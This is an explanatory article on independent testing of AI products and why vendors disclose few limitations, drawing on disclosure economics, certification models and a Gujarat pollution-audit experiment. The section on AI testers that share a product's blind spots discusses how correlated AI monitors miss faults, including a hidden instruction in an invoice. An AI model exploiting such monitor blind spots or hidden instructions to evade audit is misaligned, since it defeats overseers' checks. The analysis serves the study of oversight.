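# Independent validation and third-party testing of AI products, and why vendors disclose few limitations

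## What it means to validate an AI product independently

Independent validation means that someone with no stake in the result tests whether an AI product works as its seller claims. Their results can differ considerably from the seller's. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, reported that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the tool on patients at their own hospital and reported a score of 0.63 in 2021.

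Most organisations that use AI products rely on figures like Epic's, which come from the vendor, the company that sells or licenses the product. An in-house development team counts as the vendor when its own employer uses the product. Validation means checking whether the product performs as claimed for a stated use, and where it stops doing so. A limitation is a condition, population, task or type of error for which the product performs worse than a buyer would assume from its marketing. A product can therefore have serious limitations even if every number in its marketing is true. External validation, which the Michigan team carried out, uses data and settings that the developer did not use to build or tune the product.

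### Who does the checking

The usual names for the parties come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, covers the testing and certification of all kinds of goods. A first party provides the product being tested; this category includes its designers, owners, investors and advertisers. A second party has an interest in using the product; this category includes purchasers, as well as consumer groups and regulators who act for users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

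Whether a test counts as first-, second- or third-party depends more on who controls the work than on who carries it out. ISO/IEC class a test as first-party if a vendor hires a consultant and directs the work, and as second-party if a laboratory works under a buyer's control. By this rule the Michigan researchers, who were employees of an Epic customer, were closer to the second party than to the third. That does not make their figure less credible, since a buyer has good reason to want the truth about a tool it relies on, although this motive may be slightly weaker once the buyer has paid for the tool.

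### Validation, evaluation, audit and certification

People use these four words almost interchangeably, but each leads to a different conclusion.

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an AI testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines evaluation broadly as any documented judgement of how far something meets a set of criteria, such as an organisation's comparison of several vendors. Testing is a method of evaluation that uses a strict, repeatable procedure to produce a measurement, such as a score on a fixed set of questions. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. A developer verifies a system by checking it against the client's specification. The client validates it by checking whether it meets the need that prompted the purchase. A system can pass verification but fail validation because the specification was wrong.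 Validation also requires knowing the user's context, so a vendor who has never seen a buyer's patients or documents cannot complete it for the buyer.

An audit assesses how far a product, process or management system meets requirements set beforehand. Its conclusion is for whoever set those requirements or relies on them. If the requirements concern record-keeping, a company can pass its audit without anyone learning whether its product works.

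Certification is a third party's formal statement that something has met specified requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in the NIST guide *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, explain that tests and audits supply the evidence for this statement but are separate from it. When the supplier issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. They consider declarations suited mainly to cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. A certificate is for consumers, regulators and buyers who will never look at the evidence themselves. Its worth depends on what the standard covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, certifying a coffee pot to a standard for cord safety gives no assurance about its heating element. ISO/IEC also point out that a certificate is not a legal guarantee.

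Writers on AI do not follow this scheme, and their use of *audit* varies the most. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes an audit as an examination of outcomes, usually after deployment and in a punitive spirit, and uses *assurance* for work that also examines the development process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a far more demanding definition. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and an audit must verify a company's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* avoids the problem by using "third-party AI assessment" for all of these practices. NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification when it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating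 AI Systems* (2026) for comment in August. A buyer who hears that a product has "passed an independent audit" therefore learns little without knowing which requirements it was audited against.

### The parts of a product claim

A vendor of software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might claim in its brochure that the product "finds 90% of cases". The full result might be that in 2023, version 3 of the software, set to raise an alarm at any score above 0.4, flagged 90% of the large collapses on X-rays of adults at two teaching hospitals. The full result specifies the task, population, measure, threshold, version and date, but the brochure includes only the measure.

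Each omission can mislead a different buyer. If a claim omits the task, an emergency department may not realise that the test covered only large collapses, which its doctors would have spotted anyway. If it omits the population, a children's clinic may not realise that the test covered only adults. If the measure is vague, buyers may misread "90%" as the share of alarms that are correct.

The threshold is the score above which the software raises an alarm. Lowering it means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, and a vendor can reach almost any detection rate by setting it low enough. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning* that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not suit the setting or the real consequences of mistakes.

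Others can repeat a test only if they know which version of the product was tested and when. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, reports that replicating a test of a general-purpose model may require a near-identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that small changes in wording or settings can shift the result. Even an unchanged product can score differently later if the conditions of its use change, such as when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to admit a different mix of patients. NIST therefore describes evaluation results as time-bound, and more so for AI than for most products.

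### Three measures of performance

Tools that sort cases into "alarm" and "no alarm" usually come with one or more of three figures.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool catches, and positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose the X-ray software has a sensitivity of 90% and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a collapsed lung, it catches 90 of them and also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients. Of its 1,080 alarms, 90 are correct, so its positive predictive value is about 8%. If half of the 10,000 patients had the condition, the same software would catch 4,500 cases and raise 500 false alarms, so its positive predictive value would be 90%.

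Nothing about the software changed between the two cases. In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the condition, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of healthy patients who trigger a false alarm,

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and most alarms are false even for a good tool. A figure from a test set with many true cases therefore overstates how well a product will perform in screening. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even more misleading for rare conditions, because software that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate when 1% of patients are ill.

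AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the scale in the Epic example, is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. At 0.5, the scores rank patients no better than chance. At 1, every patient with the condition scores higher than every patient without it. Epic's figures correspond to ranking 76 to 83 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and Michigan's to 63.

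AUROC summarises how well the tool ranks patients across all possible thresholds, so it is useful for comparing tools but a poor guide to how one will perform at the threshold a hospital uses. Suppose the hospital raises the alarm threshold on the X-ray software, so that it catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags only 2% of healthy patients. In the group with 100 true cases, the software now raises 60 correct alarms and 198 false ones. The positive predictive value rises from 8% to 23%, but thirty more patients go undetected. The AUROC stays the same because the scores have not changed. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the AUROC alone how many cases the tool will miss or how often it will interrupt staff with false alarms.

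### From the test to the claim

Even a fully reported test result describes only how a product did on that test, while vendors make broader claims about what they sell. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, September 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers three steps for judging whether the broader claim holds.

The first step in validating a claim about an AI product is to decide whether it concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a construct, an abstraction such as intelligence that can only be measured through proxies. The second is to state the claim explicitly, for example "model A can be used as a calculator" or "model A is intelligent". The third is to gather evidence and judge whether it supports that particular claim. High marks on standardised mathematics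 tests are strong evidence that model A can be used as a calculator, but even success at olympiad problems does not establish that it is intelligent.

For the third step the brief supplies five questions, borrowed from the theory of psychological testing:

- Does the test cover all the relevant cases (content validity)?
- Do its results agree with a standard that others have already validated (criterion validity)?
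- Does it capture the abstract quality in question, and not something else such as skill at taking tests (construct validity)?
- Would the result hold in other settings and populations (external validity)?
- What happens in the world when people act on the score (consequential validity)?

In the longer paper behind the brief, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the importance of each question depends on how far the claim is from what the test measured. If the test measured what the claim is about, the main concerns are coverage and transfer to new settings. If the claim is about something else that can be measured, the vendor needs evidence that the test result predicts it. A claim about an abstraction needs the most evidence, because someone must first show that the test measures the abstraction at all. For the X-ray software, "flags collapsed lungs" is a claim of the first kind, while "makes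 emergency care safer" would need much more evidence than a detection rate.

Their worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. They conclude that a high score gives reasonable support to the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised scientific questions in general, because the set has no medicine, engineering or open-ended questions. It is insufficient evidence of general reasoning ability. These ratings are the authors' judgement, and they differ slightly between the brief and the paper. The brief says GPQA has been shown to generalise to other graduate-level assessments, whereas the paper says this is unverified without a comparison with other science tests. The paper's caution seems better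 founded, and the discrepancy shows how easily a claim can be overstated when it is repeated.

Readers, like vendors, often infer more from a score than it measures. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, two users see the same GPQA score of 87%. One wonders whether the model can write a research paper and the other whether it can help with school homework, though the benchmark tested neither.

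The framework has a gap when applied to product claims. Its three steps deal only with what follows from a score, not with who chose the test or whether there were other tests whose results were never released.

### What independence consists of

ISO and IEC distinguish impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, from independence, which is freedom from someone else's control or authority. A tester can be impartial while employed by the vendor, or biased despite having no ties to it. Because nobody can inspect a tester's state of mind, in practice buyers and regulators look at the arrangements around the test. The five that matter are who appoints the tester, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access to the product and the records, and who may publish the result.

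The company being tested often both chooses and pays its tester, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors of AI systems as small organisations at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. The ISO/IEC definition of a third party is based on control, and a fee alone is not obviously control, so a tester paid this way can still qualify. Whether such testers should qualify is one of the main disputes in the field.

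The scope of a test limits what the tester can find. An honest tester hired to check only a coffee pot's cord can't tell a buyer whether the heating element is safe. *Independent Evaluations*, a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), stresses disclosing an audit's scope, particularly while there are no agreed standards to audit against.

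Access conflicts with the other four. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. An academic with a grant and an ordinary customer account can choose the questions and publish the answers, but cannot see the training data or the vendor's internal test results. A firm that the vendor hires may see all of that, but on the vendor's terms. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. That may be efficient, but it lets the company being tested decide when an assessment starts and how much access the assessor gets.

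Publication is the easiest of the five to overlook. A licence can forbid customers to publish test results, and a confidentiality agreement can impose the same restriction on a hired assessor. Even when a report is published, it may leave out some of the evidence. In the essay *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research, asks whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report omits. If it does, readers cannot check the conclusion and have to trust the assessor. Buck does not condemn the practice, because it lets outsiders learn something from evidence that a company would never publish. The essay also separates assessors who produce their own facts, for instance by attacking a system to see whether it breaks, from those who review evidence the company has already assembled. Assessors who only review the company's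 evidence see just what the company chose to record, even if they are formally independent.

A validator can work outside the organisation or inside it. An outside validator may be a hired firm, an academic or a public agency. An inside validator may be an internal challenge function, a team separate from a model's developers and sponsors whose job is to criticise the model and get it changed. An internal team is a first party when it examines a model its employer built and a second party when it examines a product its employer bought, so the division between inside and outside does not match the division into three parties.

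Internal teams know the systems and have access to the records, while outside assessors bring different methods and fewer loyalties. Both the Frontier Model Forum and *Frontier AI Auditing* present outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work. An internal team's employer appoints and pays its members and decides what to disclose, so any independence the team has must come from its standing within the firm. US bank supervisors say such a team should provide "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to bring about change.

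## Theory: why sellers stay silent and why paid testers shade their reports

Vendors usually know more than their customers about where a product fails. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how much damage this kind of imbalance can do to a market, with used cars as his example.

Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, with every value equally likely, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every sale would benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars must have the same price. If that price is $1,000, only people who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of better cars then refuse to sell. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth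 only ¾*p* to buyers on average, so no cars sell.

An AI vendor can supply another customer at little cost, so it has less reason than a car owner to withdraw a good product from the market. The more likely harm is that vendors spend too little on quality. If buyers judge every product by the market average, a vendor that improves its own product raises that average slightly and shares the benefit with all its competitors.

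### The case for expecting full disclosure

Akerlof's sellers cannot prove how good their cars are. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that the outcome would be very different if sellers could prove quality for free. Both papers assume that sellers know the quality of what they sell, that buyers know they do, and that sellers can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie.

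Suppose 60 vendors sell software for reading X-rays. Twenty of the products are worth $300,000 to a hospital, twenty are worth $200,000, and twenty are worth $100,000. If no vendor publishes test results, hospitals will pay the average, $200,000.

1. The vendors of the best products can get $300,000 by publishing their results, so they publish.
2. Hospitals now know that a silent vendor has a middling or poor product, and offer silent vendors only $150,000. The middling vendors can get $200,000 by publishing, so they publish too.
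3. Only the poor vendors are still silent. Hospitals work this out and offer them $100,000, which is what they would get if they published.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman showed that it happens even with a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with, because buyers can work out which kind of seller would gain from saying nothing. Vague claims don't help the seller either. If a seller says a box holds "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. By the same logic, a hospital should read "over 90% accurate" as 90%.

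Grossman also considered products whose quality is hard to describe but whose failures are easy to see. For these products, a warranty can replace disclosure. A full warranty pays the buyer the difference in value between a working product and a failed one, so the buyer no longer needs to know the chance of failure. A seller who offers less gives buyers reason to suspect that failures are common. Grossman was surprised that warranties were not used more, and remarked that sellers of burglar alarms do not sell theft insurance. The argument is hard to apply to AI products because the proof assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure. A hospital's choice of threshold and its staff's response to alarms both affect how many patients the software misses.

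If unravelling worked for AI products, vendors would publish their limitations, and buyers could assume the worst about those that didn't. Buyers would then have little need for disclosure laws or outside testers. Grossman concluded that there is little need for disclosure laws when disclosure is free, but urged "extreme caution" in applying this result because it doesn't hold when disclosure has a cost.

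### Why unravelling fails for AI products

Good tests of AI products are expensive. They need representative cases, experts to establish the right answers, and often a customer's cooperation. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, Smith gives the standard model of disclosure when proof costs money. Vendors disclose only if their quality is above some threshold, and a vendor at the threshold does equally well whether or not it discloses. Suppose products are worth anything from $100,000 to $300,000 to hospitals, with every value equally likely, and proof costs $30,000. Vendors whose products are worth less than $160,000 then stay silent, and hospitals pay them that group's average value, $130,000. A vendor at the threshold would also be left with $130,000 after paying for proof. If proof costs $100,000 or more, no vendor discloses anything.

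A buyer may also be unable to tell whether a silent vendor knows of a flaw. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not help competitors, and the paper became best known for explaining their silence by this uncertainty. In the example of the 60 vendors, if only half of each group have tested their products, the ten good and ten middling vendors with results publish them. The ten poor vendors with results stay silent, as do the 30 that never tested. Hospitals therefore face 40 silent vendors, of which 30 have products worth $200,000 on average and ten have products worth $100,000. They pay $175,000, so a vendor that knows its product is poor gains $75,000 by staying silent like the untested vendors. If 90% of vendors had tested, the price of a silent vendor's product would fall to $125,000, so silence becomes less profitable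 as testing becomes more common.

In this example, an untested vendor would also gain by testing in secret. If testing were free, it could publish a good or middling result and withhold a poor one, and would get $225,000 on average instead of $175,000.

Smith suggests that cost is the more likely explanation for silence when a firm clearly has the information, and that Dye's explanation is more plausible when outsiders can't tell whether it does. Buyers of AI products therefore have a reason to interpret some missing figures differently from others. A vendor almost certainly knows its product's overall accuracy, so failing to publish it looks bad. A missing figure for children or for one brand of scanner is more ambiguous, because the vendor may never have measured it.

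The law can give a vendor a reason not to look for flaws in its product. If a customer who suffers harm can sue and search the vendor's files, a written record of a flaw becomes evidence that the vendor knew about it. Grossman expected sellers to respond to this threat by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, until buyers could no longer pick out what mattered. A vendor could also respond by not testing. Secret testing benefits a vendor only while the results stay secret, so the vendor has more reason to avoid testing when a court is more likely to open its files. Making vendors liable for flaws they should have found would weaken that reason.

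Performance also varies from one customer to another. Grossman's proof assumes that all buyers are identical, so that everyone ranks products in the same order and the seller knows where its own product stands. But one X-ray tool may be better for a children's hospital and another for an adult emergency department, and the vendors may not know how their tools would perform at a hospital where they have no data. Buyers can't learn this by assuming the worst about silent vendors, because nobody has the information until the buyer, or someone acting for it, runs a test.

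Finally, buyers can only be suspicious about an omission they notice. Milgrom's result holds only if they can detect whether a seller has held anything back, which means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman conceded that a buyer may not know what to ask about a product that could have very many defects, such as a house. AI products have the same problem. Milgrom also analysed buyers who can take in only a few facts, and found that the seller reports the most favourable ones. Those buyers are not fooled, because they assume that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. This is harder for a buyer who doesn't know how many facts there were.

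### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

An outside tester could overcome several of these problems, but it also needs to make a profit. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier, a firm that inspects products and decides what to tell buyers. In a range of settings, the certifier's most profitable policy is to reveal only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

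The example of the 60 vendors shows why this can be profitable. Suppose the certifier charges each vendor the same fee and publishes full results. At a fee of $100,000, the good and middling vendors are willing to pay, the poor ones stay away because they would gain nothing, and the certifier earns $4 million. Now suppose it instead issues a pass certificate with a standard so low that all 60 products meet it. Hospitals pay $200,000 for a certified product, because that is the average value of the 60 products. If they assume that any uncertified product is poor, they will pay only $100,000 for one. Every vendor is therefore willing to pay $100,000 for a certificate, and the certifier earns $6 million, even though hospitals learn nothing about which products are better.

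Some real certifiers also reveal little. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on certification, observes that firms that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a home appliance meets a standard for low energy use, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the expected energy use and cost. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out one advantage of confidentiality, which is that vendors have no reason to bribe a certifier whose certificates reveal nothing. But when vendors can choose how much to invest in quality, a certificate has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest.

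In Lizzeri's model, sellers already know their product's quality. This fits AI products poorly, since a vendor often has only a rough idea of how its product will perform elsewhere. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) allows for this by separating what the seller already believes from what a new test would reveal. In its model, a monopoly certifier offers a menu of certificates at different prices, and buyers see which one each seller chose. The most profitable menu fully reveals what sellers already believe but limits the new test data.

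The certifier holds back test data so that it can charge sellers with better products more. If it offers a more informative test to sellers who expect poor results, sellers who expect good results will want that test too, since they are more likely to do well on it. To keep them on the option meant for them, the certifier must lower their fee. In one worked example from Celik and Strausz, the certifier provides no new test data, even though producing it would cost nothing. Celik and Strausz conclude that policy should encourage certifiers to gather more data. The result depends on a single certifier charging fees fixed in advance, so it may not apply to the AI testing market, where buyers and vendors can choose among several firms.

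### Shopping for a favourable test

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition can also make matters worse if the vendor chooses which reports buyers see.

Suppose an AI product answers 80% of questions correctly, and a vendor hires five testing firms. Each firm honestly tests it on its own random set of 200 questions. The standard error, the typical distance between a test score and the true figure, is

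√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The highest of five independent scores is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true figure, which here means a best report of about 83.3%. That report has roughly a 97% chance of overstating the product's accuracy. If the vendor publishes only that report, the buyer is misled even if every statement in it is true and every tester is honest. A competitor that sold an identical product but paid for only one test would appear 3.3 points worse on average.

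Larger tests reduce the problem. With 2,000 questions per test, the best of five would average about 81%. Disagreement over methods makes it worse. If the firms' scores typically differed from the true figure by five points, the best would average almost 86%. A buyer who knew there had been five tests could correct for the selection, but one who sees a single report cannot know how much to subtract. A vendor can get the same benefit from a public leaderboard by privately entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score.

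Economists have modeled how credit ratings become inflated when companies pay for ratings of the debt they issue. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed that published ratings can be inflated even when every agency is honest, if issuers publish only their best ratings and investors don't account for this. Inflation is more likely for complex assets because agencies' ratings of them differ more. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) also allowed for agencies that inflate ratings to win business. In their model, competition among agencies can make investors worse off because issuers have more agencies to choose from.

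Like such an agency, an AI testing firm that vendors choose and pay must weigh future fees against its reputation. If a lenient report would bring the firm $200,000 in repeat work and being caught would cost it $2 million, leniency is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 10%. That chance may well be low for AI products, since both the vendor and the tester can blame a later failure on conditions at the customer's site. One remedy is to stop the tested company from choosing and paying its own tester, which researchers tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

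### AI testers that share the product's blind spots

Even a tester with no financial stake can miss what the product misses, especially when the tester is itself an AI system, perhaps based on the same underlying model as the product. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models this for AI agents, systems that use software tools and act with limited supervision. Its main example is an agent that checks a company's invoices and flags suspicious ones.

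Suppose the agent misses a given fault with probability *a*, the AI tester misses it with probability *b*, and the correlation between the two misses is *r*. The covariance of the misses is the probability that both occur minus *ab*. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which for yes-or-no events are √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). Rearranging gives

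P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If both have the same miss rate *p*, this simplifies to *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). Two independent systems that each miss 20% of faults would both miss 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 12%. The tester would then miss 60% of the faults that got past the agent, although it misses only 20% of all faults.

Adding more testers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair among *n* testers has correlation *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

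*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent testers. At *r* = 0.5, five testers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring AI-generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits. It does suggest that buying models from different vendors is not enough to make their errors independent. Separately written software has a similar problem. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict.

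Some faults, such as an instruction hidden in an invoice, may defeat every tester built on the same model family, so adding more testers from that family would not help catch them. The correlation between pairs of testers cannot show how common these faults are, because the same correlation could arise if some faults were just harder to catch than others. Researchers would need panels of at least three testers to begin to tell the difference.

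Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. The principal axis covers who controls the auditor, the substrate axis covers which technical components the auditor shares with the system it audits, and the evidence axis covers who could have altered the records.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The system's own account |
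| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs that reveal later changes |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components | Records that also resist fabrication at the outset |

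An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on three axes. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it used the audited company's model and relied on the system's account of itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the minimum because one weakness can be enough to spoil an audit. An auditor under the company's control can sign anything, one with the audited system's blind spots misses the same faults, and falsified records can support any conclusion. But a grade of 1 may be worse on one axis than on another, and the overall grade doesn't show which axis is weak, so they recommend publishing all three grades. A high grade also doesn't mean the records are complete, since a tamper-proof log may cover only part of what happened.

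Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate from assumed values that a conventional internal audit would surface only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They assume that the agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of its misses come from causes it shares with an AI tester from the same model family. The tester would then catch only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what the tester finds, which gives the 5.9%. Under other values they consider plausible, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors might find themselves.

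Under the same assumptions, and with tamper-evident records in both audits, an outside firm using the audited company's model family detects and reports 8.9% of the faults in its worst category, compared with 51.6% for an internal team using unrelated technology. If this were true of real audits, a buyer would do better to ask which model the tester used than who employed it. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose testing this by planting known faults in AI agents and counting how many each kind of tester catches, but they have not run the experiment.

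## Experiments on auditors, disclosure and conflicts of interest

Researchers have tested two of the theory's predictions on people: that sellers disclose their quality when proof is free, and that testers who depend on the companies they test report too favourably. The experiments support the second prediction much better than the first.

### Do buyers treat silence as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran laboratory games in which a sender had private information and could share it with a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' decisions to withhold closely followed their beliefs about how receivers would react, and those beliefs were accurate on average.

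In the earlier example of the 60 vendors, the last group to stay silent had products worth $100,000 each. If hospitals are too trusting and pay $130,000 for a silent vendor's product, each of these vendors gains $30,000 by publishing nothing. The better vendors still publish, so the missing results are for the products that buyers most need to know about. This can happen even if testing costs nothing and every vendor has results.

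The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool once in several years, and never learns what the vendor left out, is in much the same position. Unlike a player in a laboratory, however, the hospital can ask for the missing figure.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Outside testing could make up for buyers' misplaced trust, but the company under test usually hires the tester. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes work with the pollution regulator in Gujarat to create a third-party audit market in which firms did not hire their own auditors. The researchers knew of no existing market like this.

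Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state had needed an annual audit. Plants in the class studied hired a certified private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors but rarely did more than a formal review of the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

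The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

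The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, which showed how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

Auditors under the old system often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, compared with 56% for the colleges. Duflo and colleagues treat this 29-percentage-point gap as the rate of false compliance reports.

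The reform cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. At the reformed plants, 39% of particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks. The reform also did nothing about plants that filed no audit, which made up about 30% of each group in the first year.

Plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern probably arose because only the worst polluters had much to fear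 from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

### The same auditors under different incentives

One possible explanation is that the better-paid scheme attracted more honest firms. The researchers could check this because some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in 2009 and fifteen in 2010. They used auditor fixed effects, a statistical method that gives each firm its own baseline, so the estimate comes only from differences between a firm's reports on reformed plants and its reports on ordinary plants.

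Within the same audit firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if it came from a plant under the reformed terms. The difference across all firms was 15 points. So a firm's reports depended on the terms it worked under, not just on how honest the firm was. The comparison also counts against the idea that extra income made auditors more careful, since a firm with more income could have taken more care at every plant.

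The evidence is weaker on a stricter measure, the difference between an auditor's reading and the college's reading of the same pollutant. This measure accounts for real changes in pollution but is available for far fewer readings. The within-firm improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, with a *p*-value of 0.12, so it could be due to chance.

The effect of each part of the reform is unknown, because every reformed plant got the whole package and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whoever paid the fee. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent readings.

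The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at reformed plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. The Gujarat experiment provides no direct evidence for a scheme that only pools AI assessors' fees.

### Can anyone repeat the measurement for AI?

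Audited companies pay for most third-party audits of algorithms, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, so the same conflict of interest arises there. The remedy is harder to copy because it depended on checking auditors' readings against a second set. An engineering college could sample the same chimney by the same method, and a consistent gap between its readings and an auditor's was good evidence of false reporting.

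Some AI claims can be checked even more reliably than chimney emissions, because the test data do not change from week to week. A second tester can run the same version of X-ray software on the same images, at the same threshold, and compare its alarms with confirmed diagnoses.

For a claim such as "makes emergency care safer", two honest testers could reach different results because they chose different outcomes or followed patients for different periods. Nobody could base the testers' pay on accuracy without first agreeing on what to measure. Pollution auditors also worked with a legal limit and a regulator that could shut plants down. Where an AI product has neither, an accurate report may change little unless buyers act on it.

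Random assignment would also need adjusting for AI. It is simple when audits take a few days and many firms can do them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and the same would apply to an assessor who needs months to understand a developer's internal systems. They also warn that, because their experiment lasted only two years, it might have ended before the organizations being audited began colluding with auditors.

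### Bias that auditors do not notice

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for a bias that people might not recognise in themselves, whereas an auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false.

In the first experiment, 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. That difference is modest, but the auditors had nothing to gain from either answer and good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence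 and bias". Asking some of them to work out their own figures before they saw the company's made no significant difference.

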